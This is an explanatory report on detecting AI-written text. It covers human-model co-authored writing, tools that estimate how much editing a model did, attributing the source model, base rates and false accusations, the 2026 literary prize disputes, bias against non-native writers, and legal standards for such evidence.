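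The editing that Karr and colleagues call "light" may not have been very light. Their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human-like, not just fix grammar, so edits that only fixed mistakes might trigger fewer flags. The texts were also published abstracts, not student essays. Among the polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 70% in computer science and 92% in theology.

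It has become hard to find texts that are certainly human. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unpolished abstracts from those years and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Some of the authors had probably used a model themselves, so nobody can tell how many of these flags were mistakes.

Using more categories can avoid some of the trouble. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates the creator of a text from its editor, which gives four classes. It puts human text polished by a model and model text edited by a person in separate classes, because the creator supplies the framework. Many detectors put both in a single "mixed" class, although a teacher might well allow one and forbid the other.

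### Human ideas in machine prose

Desai and colleagues made a similar distinction between ideas, meaning what the author decided to say (including the claims, the events and their order), and prose, meaning the wording. If a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or rewrote the prose, the correct answer in their test was "human" for the ideas and "AI" for the prose. The table shows how often detectors wrongly labelled the prose "human".

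| Detector | Fully machine-made texts missed | Human ideas in machine prose missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10.5% | 46.6% |
| ProseLens | 6.6% | 51.8% |

The leading closed models judged the prose correctly in 77% to 81% of these mixed texts. ProseLens, a neural network trained for this task, was correct in 48%. Every detector in the table missed far more of the mixed texts than of the fully machine-written ones.

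Some of these misses are arguably correct answers, because only an estimated machine share of 0.5 or more counted as "AI". If a model changed 2% of the words in a human essay, a detector that answered 0.02 would be exactly right about the share but would be scored as a miss. The averages don't show how many of the misses are like this, so the 19% to 23% for the leading closed models is probably too pessimistic for texts that a model substantially rewrote.

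The same models were much better at recognising that the ideas were human, which they did correctly for 96% to 99% of the mixed texts. A detector that gives separate answers for ideas and wording can therefore often describe a polished essay accurately, while one that gives a single answer must call the essay either human or machine-written and omit the other's contribution.

Counted features work less well for detecting human text that a model has edited. Shan and colleagues had three open-weight models edit 1,000 human texts, with instructions ranging from fixing the grammar to adding detail, and obtained about 273,000 edited versions. A classifier trained on the same 14 features as before separated edited texts from fully machine-written ones with an AUC of 0.98, but its AUC for separating edited texts from unedited human ones was only 0.80.

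Polishing turned out not to be a weaker version of machine writing, with its varied vocabulary and high entropy. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied, and on average it lowered entropy. Its strongest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content instead of grammar, which fell. Shan and colleagues report this effect as

d = average change from original to edited version / standard deviation of those changes

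For lexical density, d was −3.10. This formula measures how consistent a change is, not how large it is compared with the differences between writers. Suppose editing lowers the share of content words by an average of 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so d is −3. If ordinary human texts vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, a text 3 points below average is not unusual. With bell-shaped scores, this feature alone would give an AUC of about 0.64. Someone with the original could see the change easily, but a detector normally has only the edited version.

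A small version of EditLens, a neural network that Thai and colleagues built specifically for edited writing, did much better at this task, with an AUC of 0.97. It used the words themselves, and detected 91% of the edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

### From a label to an amount

EditLens scores how much a model has edited a text on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a yes-or-no label treats a corrected comma and a complete rewrite the same. Thai and colleagues designed EditLens for texts in which the person's and the model's contributions can't be separated. When a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, for example, each sentence combines the person's idea with the model's wording, and there is no sensible way to divide the words between them. This differs from a text in which a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, where every sentence has a single author.

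To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues needed texts with a known amount of editing. They took human texts that predated chat models, and three models edited them according to a list of 303 instructions. With both versions available, they could measure the change. One of their two measures compares all the short phrases in the edited version with those in the original:

amount of editing = 1 − (phrases with a close match in the original / all phrases in the edited version)

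A phrase can match without being identical, so a synonym doesn't necessarily count as a change. If an edited essay contains 400 overlapping phrases and 300 of them have a close match in the original, the amount of change is 0.25. If the model only deletes a paragraph, every remaining phrase has a match and the amount is 0. The other measure compares embeddings of the two versions.

A neural network then learned to predict the amount of editing from the edited version alone. Its score is the average of four editing levels, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. For example, if the levels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the score is about 0.37. Without the original, even a perfect network could at best estimate the average amount of editing behind texts like the one it was given. A person whose own writing resembles model-edited text could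 therefore get a high score.

With two cut-offs, the score can sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. EditLens put 9.8% of test texts in the wrong class, compared with 25.3% for GPTZero and 27.0% for Pangram. The comparison favours EditLens, because Thai and colleagues trained it on texts they had made and labelled in the same way as the test texts, while the other two had learned different definitions. EditLens's F1 score fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, a kind of text missing from its training data, and to 0.850 on texts by a model it was not trained on. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Pangram Labs.

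The score is fairly rough for any single text. On a separate collection of texts that models had polished to different degrees, its correlation with the amount of change in the wording was 0.80, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation in that amount (0.80 squared). That is good enough for comparing groups of texts. But a school that allowed editing up to some limit would need to know how often a text below the limit scores above it, and that error rate can't be calculated from a correlation or a three-way accuracy.

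Two texts with the same amount of editing can also have had quite different treatment. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, therefore split the amount into two parts:

S = Q × M

where Q is the share of words that the model edited and M is the average size of those edits, from 0 to 1. If a model lightly changes 80% of the words (M = 0.25), S is 0.20. If it replaces 25% of the words with quite different ones (M = 0.8), S is also 0.20. MixDetect estimates both parts for each word. In tests, it gave an edited word a higher score than an unedited one 88.5% of the time.

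Bao and colleagues used 86 sets of essays to test whether MixDetect responds to any careful revision or only to machine editing. Each set contained a person's first draft, the same person's second draft and a version that a model had edited. The average score was 0.011 for both human drafts and 0.594 for the model's version, which scored highest in all 86 sets. This is good evidence that MixDetect responds to something specific to machine editing, although 86 sets are too few to measure a small false positive rate.

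### Machine drafts that people have revised

Much less is known about the opposite case, in which a model writes a draft and a person revises it. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) tested 14 tools, and none recognised all the machine-written texts that a person had edited or a program had paraphrased. One of the better tools missed one of 18 unedited machine texts, three of nine that people had edited, and seven of nine paraphrased ones. The samples are small, and the tools are now three years old.

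*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test built from 2,187 answers by ten open-weight models. Experienced editors corrected the facts and improved the style of each answer. They were advised to change 20% to 40% of the text but changed about 70% on average, and some said it was easier to rewrite whole sections. Two other models also edited each answer.

The next table shows the AUC of three detectors in separating these texts from human answers to the same prompts. Binoculars compares how well two language models predict a text, and the second method averages one model's log probabilities.

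| Detector | Unedited machine text | After an expert's edit | After an edit by Llama 3.1 | After an edit by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average log probability (Qwen2-7B) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector (base) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The expert's edit brought Binoculars' performance most of the way down to chance, while an edit by another model made only a modest difference. The performance of the simpler log probability method fell less than half as much after the expert's edit, so the effect of human editing varies by detector. The RoBERTa detector performed poorly before any editing and no better than chance afterwards.

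Artemova and colleagues also scored the texts under both definitions. In one set of tests, an answer still counted as machine-written after the expert edited it. In another, the edited version counted as human, and the detector had to separate it from the unedited draft. Binoculars did this with an AUC of 0.77. A detector was therefore supposed to give the same edited text a high score in one test and a low score in the other. Both definitions are defensible when 70% of the text has been changed.

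Newer detectors of editing respond when a person revises a machine draft. On texts from Beemo, the EditLens score fell after the expert's edit in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. Bao and colleagues trained two versions of MixDetect, one with fully machine-written texts among its examples and one without. The version trained with them gave a lower score after the edit in 70.4% of cases on Beemo and 78.0% on another collection, in which professional writers had edited machine-written passages. The version trained without them did slightly worse on Beemo, at 66.5%, but much better on the professional writers' edits, at 96.8%.

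The share of texts whose scores fell is not an error rate, because it doesn't show how many texts crossed a detector's cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a detector would still flag a text whose score dropped from 0.95 to 0.70, but it would miss one whose score dropped from 0.60 to 0.40.

There is no good measurement of how often the best detectors of 2026 miss a machine draft that a person has revised. Artemova and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and used drafts from models that are now old. Desai and colleagues tested current detectors, but none of their four cases was a revised draft. The closest case was stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. The leading closed models correctly labelled the prose human in at least 96% of these stories, but the share in which they identified the ideas as a machine's ranged from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Claude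 Fable 5.2. Even after someone replaces all of a model's wording, evidence of the model's role may remain in the plot, though most detectors don't look for it.

### Machine text that another model has rewritten

Machine-written text is still machine-written under nearly any definition after an ordinary edit by a second model, and Binoculars' results on Beemo suggest that it often remains detectable. But tools sold for disguising machine writing can prevent detection. After one such tool had processed the machine-written and machine-polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of them.

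Identifying the original model after a rewrite is harder, because the words now come from a different model. Sun and colleagues studied this with the five chat models and the four smaller open-weight models from their main experiment. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every answer, translate it into Chinese, or summarise it in one paragraph. They then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text and tested whether it could identify the model behind the original answer.

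| Version of the answers | Right model named: five chat models | Right model named: four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

The most surprising result is that the classifier still made errors on only about 8% of the answers after translation, which left none of the original English wording except perhaps some names. Word counts therefore can't be the only clue, although the earlier shuffling test showed that they were enough to identify most of the unchanged answers.

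Sun and colleagues conclude that each model's style lies partly in the content of its answers. Suppose two models answer a question about choosing a bicycle. One lists six factors, explains each and ends with a warning about price, while the other only lists three factors. A faithful paraphrase or translation of the first answer keeps the factors, explanations and warning. A one-paragraph summary drops most of them, which fits the much lower accuracy on summaries.

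Layout may explain some of this too. When Sun and colleagues replaced every word in the chat models' answers with a placeholder, keeping only the headings, lists, bold type and similar formatting, a classifier still identified the right model for 73.1% of the answers. If GPT-4o mini preserved some of that formatting when it paraphrased or translated the answers, the classifier could have used it. A summary in a single paragraph would have removed nearly all of it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of layout from that of content.

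These accuracies also depend on knowledge that an investigator usually wouldn't have. The classifier learned from thousands of answers that the same program had rewritten in the same way, and it chose from a short list that always included the right model. Someone with one suspicious essay may not know that anyone rewrote it, let alone with which model.

Because GPT-4o mini rewrote every answer, any habits it added were the same for all the candidates and couldn't help to tell them apart. The test shows that traces of the original model survive rewriting, but it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on unedited answers would classify a rewritten answer as the original model's or as GPT's.

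Editing models leave their own marks on a text. Shan and colleagues compared three editors and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B raised the entropy of human texts, although the three lowered it on average. GPT-OSS also kept the texts at about their original length and made them much easier to read, according to one standard formula. A rewritten text therefore probably combines the editor's wording with the original writer's choice of content. A method that relies on common words, such as Delta, might point to the editor, while one that relies on content might point to the original writer. Nobody seems to have measured how often each happens.

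The same probably holds when a person wrote the original. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the people who wrote human texts, and found that an AI paraphrase only partly hid the author, because clues in the content remained.

Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, try to use content directly, because a paraphrase changes words more than it changes an argument. Their software represents the structure of a text's reasoning as a graph. In graphs of this kind, the points are statements, and the lines between them show, for example, which statement supports another. If an essay makes one claim, gives two reasons for it and answers an objection, a paraphrase should produce much the same graph. A neural network designed for graphs then learns which patterns of reasoning are typical of each model.

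Kikteva and colleagues compared their method with a Longformer, a neural network that classifies the text itself. Their method was up to 27 percentage points better on texts that a program had paraphrased or translated into another language and back. It was 19 points better on texts by model versions missing from the training data. The second result matters because new versions were also the main weakness of ATLAS.

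The 27-point lead is the largest under any of these conditions, and it doesn't measure how often the method is wrong. An improvement from 40% to 67% and one from 70% to 97% are both 27 points, but a classifier that is wrong a third of the time would be of little use to an investigator. The method also needs a text that contains some reasoning, and a product description or a short scene from a story may have no argument to extract. Any mistake the software makes in finding the statements carries over into the graph.

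There is even less evidence on naming the model when a person and a model wrote the text together. Desai and colleagues tested naming the lab only on unedited machine texts. The closest result is the earlier one for ATLAS, which was right less than half the time on texts in which a model had revised and continued human writing. There is no good measurement of how often current methods name the right lab after a person has revised a model's draft.

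## What a detector's result proves about one text

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A teacher with one flagged essay needs a different figure, the chance that a machine wrote it. That chance depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of machine-written essays among all those the teacher checks.

### Base rates

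Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of the essays are machine-written, the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 honest students. If only 10 are machine-written, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 honest students, so slightly more than half of the flagged students are innocent. The table shows the same calculation for a false positive rate of 0.01%.

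| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | Machine-written essays caught | Honest writers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 0.1 | 98.9% |

At the lower rate, which the best detectors reached on Desai and colleagues' benchmarks, the school would accuse an honest writer about once in every 10,000 essays. The base rate then hardly matters, provided the detector is that accurate on this school's essays.

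### When several detectors agree

People who doubt a flag often try a second detector. If two detectors each flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, both will flag only one human text in 10,000. But if the second detector also flags half of the human texts that the first one gets wrong, both will flag one in 200, and requiring them to agree only halves the false positive rate.

Detectors probably share some of their errors, because they are trained on similar texts and respond to similar writing habits. Karr and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores. Part of that correlation comes from both detectors being right, since the calculation included machine rewrites as well as the original abstracts. But both scores also tended to rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, so a person who naturally writes that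 way may score high on both. The study can't show how often the two detectors wrongly flag the same text, because neither flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, the only ones that were certainly written by people.

Checking a text with several detectors can increase the risk of a false accusation. If four independent detectors each have a 1% false positive rate, someone who reports every text that any of them flags will accuse nearly 4% of honest writers. Dated drafts are more useful as a second piece of evidence, because an unusual style that misleads a detector doesn't affect the dates of someone's files.

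### Stating a result

A likelihood ratio states how much a result should change someone's mind:

likelihood ratio = chance of this result if a machine wrote the text / chance of this result if a person did

For the school's first detector, a flag has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 10 machine-written essays in 1,000, the odds start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. After a flag they are 90 to 99, a probability of 48%, as in the table. An expert can report the ratio and let whoever knows the rest of the case estimate the starting odds.

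The same calculation for a clean result gives a ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, which cuts the odds of machine authorship to about a tenth of what they were. But against someone who uses a disguising tool, the ratio is close to 1, so a clean result barely changes the odds.

Reporting only that a text was flagged also loses information, because a score just over the threshold gets the same label as the highest possible score. A ratio for a narrow band of scores is more informative. If 60% of machine texts and 0.1% of human texts fall in the top band, the ratio for that band is 600. If 5% and 0.5% fall in the band just above the threshold, the ratio there is only 10.

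Most users would prefer a detector to give the probability that a machine wrote the text. A detector's scores are calibrated if, among all the texts it scores at 0.9, 90% are machine-written. The percentage a detector displays may not be calibrated. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that in late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. A single mistake doesn't prove poor calibration, since even a calibrated detector would be wrong on 1.3% of texts with that score. Checking calibration requires many texts of known origin.

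In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) sorted paragraphs of known origin into bands by how far each one's score was from the cut-off, then calculated the share their classifier had labelled correctly in each band. They labelled a paragraph of unknown origin only if its score was at least as far from the cut-off as the first band in which at least 98% of the labels were correct.

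That 98% applies to a particular mix of texts, in which the smaller of the two classes made up at least 40% of the paragraphs. If a "machine" label is right 98% of the time when half the paragraphs are machine-written, its likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. When only 1% are machine-written, the same label is right about 33% of the time. A probability calibrated on one collection therefore needs adjusting before anyone applies it to another.

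### A limit on false accusations

Another approach is to choose an acceptable false positive rate first and build the test around it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, compare a suspected text with a large set of human texts from before ChatGPT. Their software gives every text a score, which is higher for more machine-like writing, and calculates a p-value:

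p = (1 + number of human texts with a higher score) / (1 + number of human texts)

If 4 of 999 human texts score higher than the suspected one, p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. A user with a 1% limit would flag the text.

A new human text of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so only about 1% of such texts will land in the top 1%. That rate doesn't depend on which model the suspect might have used. A future model that writes exactly like people would go undetected, but it wouldn't cause more false accusations.

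Zhou and colleagues prove that the false positive rate approaches the chosen limit as the number of human texts grows. They assume that honest writers' texts score like the human texts in the comparison set. They found that scores vary widely between kinds of writing, so they keep separate comparison sets for eight categories, such as news, legislation and user reviews. If the user doesn't name a category, the software reports the largest of the eight p-values, which is the most cautious choice. The eight categories don't include student essays or fiction, so the guarantee doesn't cover either.

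With a limit of 1%, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 2.7% across the eight categories of human text. News had the highest rate, but the published rates appear to be based on about 150 texts per category, so 2.7% would be only four articles. A better test used an outside benchmark with 2,000 human texts and 2,000 by GPT-4.

| Chosen limit | Human texts flagged | GPT-4 texts caught |
|---|---|---|
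| 1% | 0.7% | 45.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 90.6% |

With 2,000 texts, 12.7% is too far above the limit to be chance, so these human texts evidently scored slightly differently from the comparison sets. The method stayed within the stricter limits, but at the 1% limit it missed more than half of the machine texts.

A p-value of 0.005 means that about one human text in 200 would look at least as machine-like as the one tested. It is easy to misread as a 0.5% chance that the writer is innocent. A university that tests 10,000 human-written essays should expect about 50 results that low.

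### Estimating the share in a collection

It is easier to estimate how much of a collection is machine-written than to judge one text in it, because a researcher can subtract the expected false positives from the total without knowing which texts they are:

machine-written share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suvanto and colleagues examined 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Parliament, dating from 2021 to April 2026. They had trained a classifier for each language on older texts and on versions of those texts that Gemini and GPT models (only Gemini for Swedish) wrote from summaries. They classified each text as a whole, then paragraph by paragraph. In the second pass, they flagged a text if at least one paragraph looked machine-written.

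| Texts | Flagged as a whole | Flagged for at least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 session | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 session | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The texts in the first row for each country predate ChatGPT, so their flags are almost certainly false and give a baseline. For the latest Swedish session, the formula puts the share of motions with machine-written passages at 9.5% if the paragraph test catches 90% of them, and at 17% if it catches only 50%. Nobody knows the detection rate, because the politicians may have used other models or edited the output, and none of the texts disclosed AI use.

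The baseline may also change. The share of UK paragraphs flagged rose to 3.51% in 2022, although ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year. With roughly 800 statements a year, the rise could be chance, or the statements may have changed in style or subject. Assuming a 90% detection rate, using 2022 as the baseline lowers the estimate for 2026 only from 15% to 14%.

The study is good evidence that machine writing in both parliaments has increased, but much weaker evidence that any one politician's flagged statement was machine-written. People probably wrote nearly all of the statements that the classifier flagged in 2022. Even in 2026, if the false positive rate is still 2.35%, about one in eight flagged UK statements would be written entirely by people.

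### The prize disputes of 2026

In May 2026, readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI for "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, which found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and two other writers' stories. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners, asked Claude whether AI had written Nazir's story. *Granta* later ended its partnership with the prize.

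Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, cleared all the regional winners of using AI. The foundation had discussed the writing process with each winner, consulted the judges, and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Nazir then won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries.

A similar dispute followed in October. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. The prize's organisers had an independent forensic investigator analyse the metadata of his drafts, four Word documents with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. They also interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the story's first publisher. They found no evidence of AI use and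 let the award stand.

In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), *The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had labelled all 25 previous winning stories human. This evidence is relevant because the stories are from the right genre, but 25 are too few to establish a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 11% of such stories would have about a one in twenty chance of labelling all 25 human. If the Caine Prize's conclusion is right, Pangram was wrong about one of the 26 winning stories.

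That result seems to conflict with Pangram's clean record on thousands of benchmark texts, perhaps because the benchmarks contain few stories like these. Readers and journalists also test a great many published stories and report the ones a detector flags, so even very rare errors will make the news.

Investigations don't always clear the writer. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after looking into a similar allegation, which Orélien denies.

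An accusation can do harm without any formal penalty. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client emailed her to say several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it herself and believes she lost the job because of the flags, though the client says she chose someone else for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas so that her writing will look more human. Only her own account supports her claim that she wrote the sample, whereas Shane's case is a certain false positive because Shane's book came out before chat models existed.

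### Bias against groups of writers

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for some writers than its average. In the best-known example, from 2023, researchers tested seven detectors on English essays that Chinese students had written for a language exam. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers. The researchers attributed this to the essays' low perplexity, which means that a language model could easily predict their wording. Someone with a limited vocabulary tends to choose common words, which are easier to predict.

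That finding applies to an older kind of detector. Pangram was not available at the time, and according to NPR, most studies of it have found no false positives on non-native English writing. Those results are encouraging, but they don't establish a false positive rate for every detector or group.

Karr and colleagues found that detectors flagged some academic fields far more often than others. Among unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. They take this as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which makes a false positive rate above about 4% unlikely for that period. Unless theologians' own writing has changed since then, many of the recent flags probably reflect AI use.

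A rule that relies on a detector can be unfair even when the detector is right about the text. Students writing in a second language have more reason to use a model for translation or grammar. If a university treats every flag as cheating, these students will face more penalties, even if the detector never mistakes human prose for a machine's.

The number of false accusations also depends on whom people choose to test. If editors check one group's stories three times as often as another's, honest writers in that group will face three times as many false accusations, even if the detector's error rates are the same for both groups. All the writers in the prize disputes that NPR describes are nonwhite, a pattern that Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls racism. Judging whether she is right would take more than the detectors' error rates. It would also take a record of which prizewinners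 people chose to test, and nobody has published one.

### What courts ask for

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to use as evidence. The Supreme Court set out the criteria in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and extended them in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). The judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely scientists in the field accept it.

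*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* argues that AI detectors struggle to meet these criteria, mainly because they make errors on non-native writers' text and simple tricks defeat them. In one study it describes, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets made seven detectors no more accurate than chance. The error rates it relies on are mostly from 2023 to 2025, and the best detectors have improved since. But a court would still need an error rate for the version the expert used, measured at the same threshold and on the same kind of writing.

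The review recommends that linguists validate their methods on matching genres, report error rates for different groups of writers, and estimate how much AI was involved and how uncertain that estimate is. It advises against relying on a detector alone when the stakes are high. Linguists should also consider AI involvement when people dispute which person wrote a document, since a defence lawyer can now suggest that a model wrote or altered it. A false "machine" label could then help a guilty defendant.

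Traditional forensic linguists often combine many ordinary clues. In the Unabomber case, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Each expression is common, so the evidence was that all twelve appeared together. Someone who uses one formal phrase is more likely to use another, so an expert can't just multiply the expressions' probabilities, and the same is true when combining results from several detectors.

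An expert can at least show a court those twelve expressions. Suvanto and colleagues want detectors to be equally open, so that an accused person can inspect the reasons for a flag. Their classifier adds up a weight for every word and pair of words, and anyone can see which ones pushed the total towards "machine". Seeing the weights might reveal that the flag came from a long quotation or a standard official phrase, though it doesn't make the label correct.

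### Whether a score can justify a penalty

The arguments for using detectors are that the best ones have low error rates and that doing without them causes problems. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily closed to new ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he told NPR that some of them could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. Rejecting a story without accusing its writer protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who isn't told the reason can't correct a mistaken finding.

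NPR cites a June 2026 study in which Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 academic papers that people had rewritten from machine text. The sample is small, but the result suggests a good detector can find cases that an editor would miss.

Karr and colleagues reject any penalty based on a detector's score alone. Their strongest argument is that a rule punishing every flag puts a student who openly uses a model to improve her English at higher risk than one who has it write the whole essay and then disguises the text. Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that a model had only polished, but almost none of the machine texts that had gone through a disguising tool. A lower false positive rate on purely human text would not remove this difference in risk.

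If a leading detector with a false positive rate near 0.01% labels a long English text entirely machine-written, that would be strong evidence that a machine wrote it, so calling such a result "weak evidence" seems too dismissive. But the false positive rate may be higher for the kind of text being tested, and the result would not show whether the writer broke a rule.

Both sides agree that someone should check a flag before acting on it. Karr and colleagues would pair every flag with the student's drafting history, and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing anyone based on a detector's result alone. A reasonable rule would let a flag prompt a private request for drafts, but allow penalties only when other evidence supports the flag. Kundizeza got that kind of inquiry only after a national magazine had published the accusation, and he told NPR that some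 people still believe the score.
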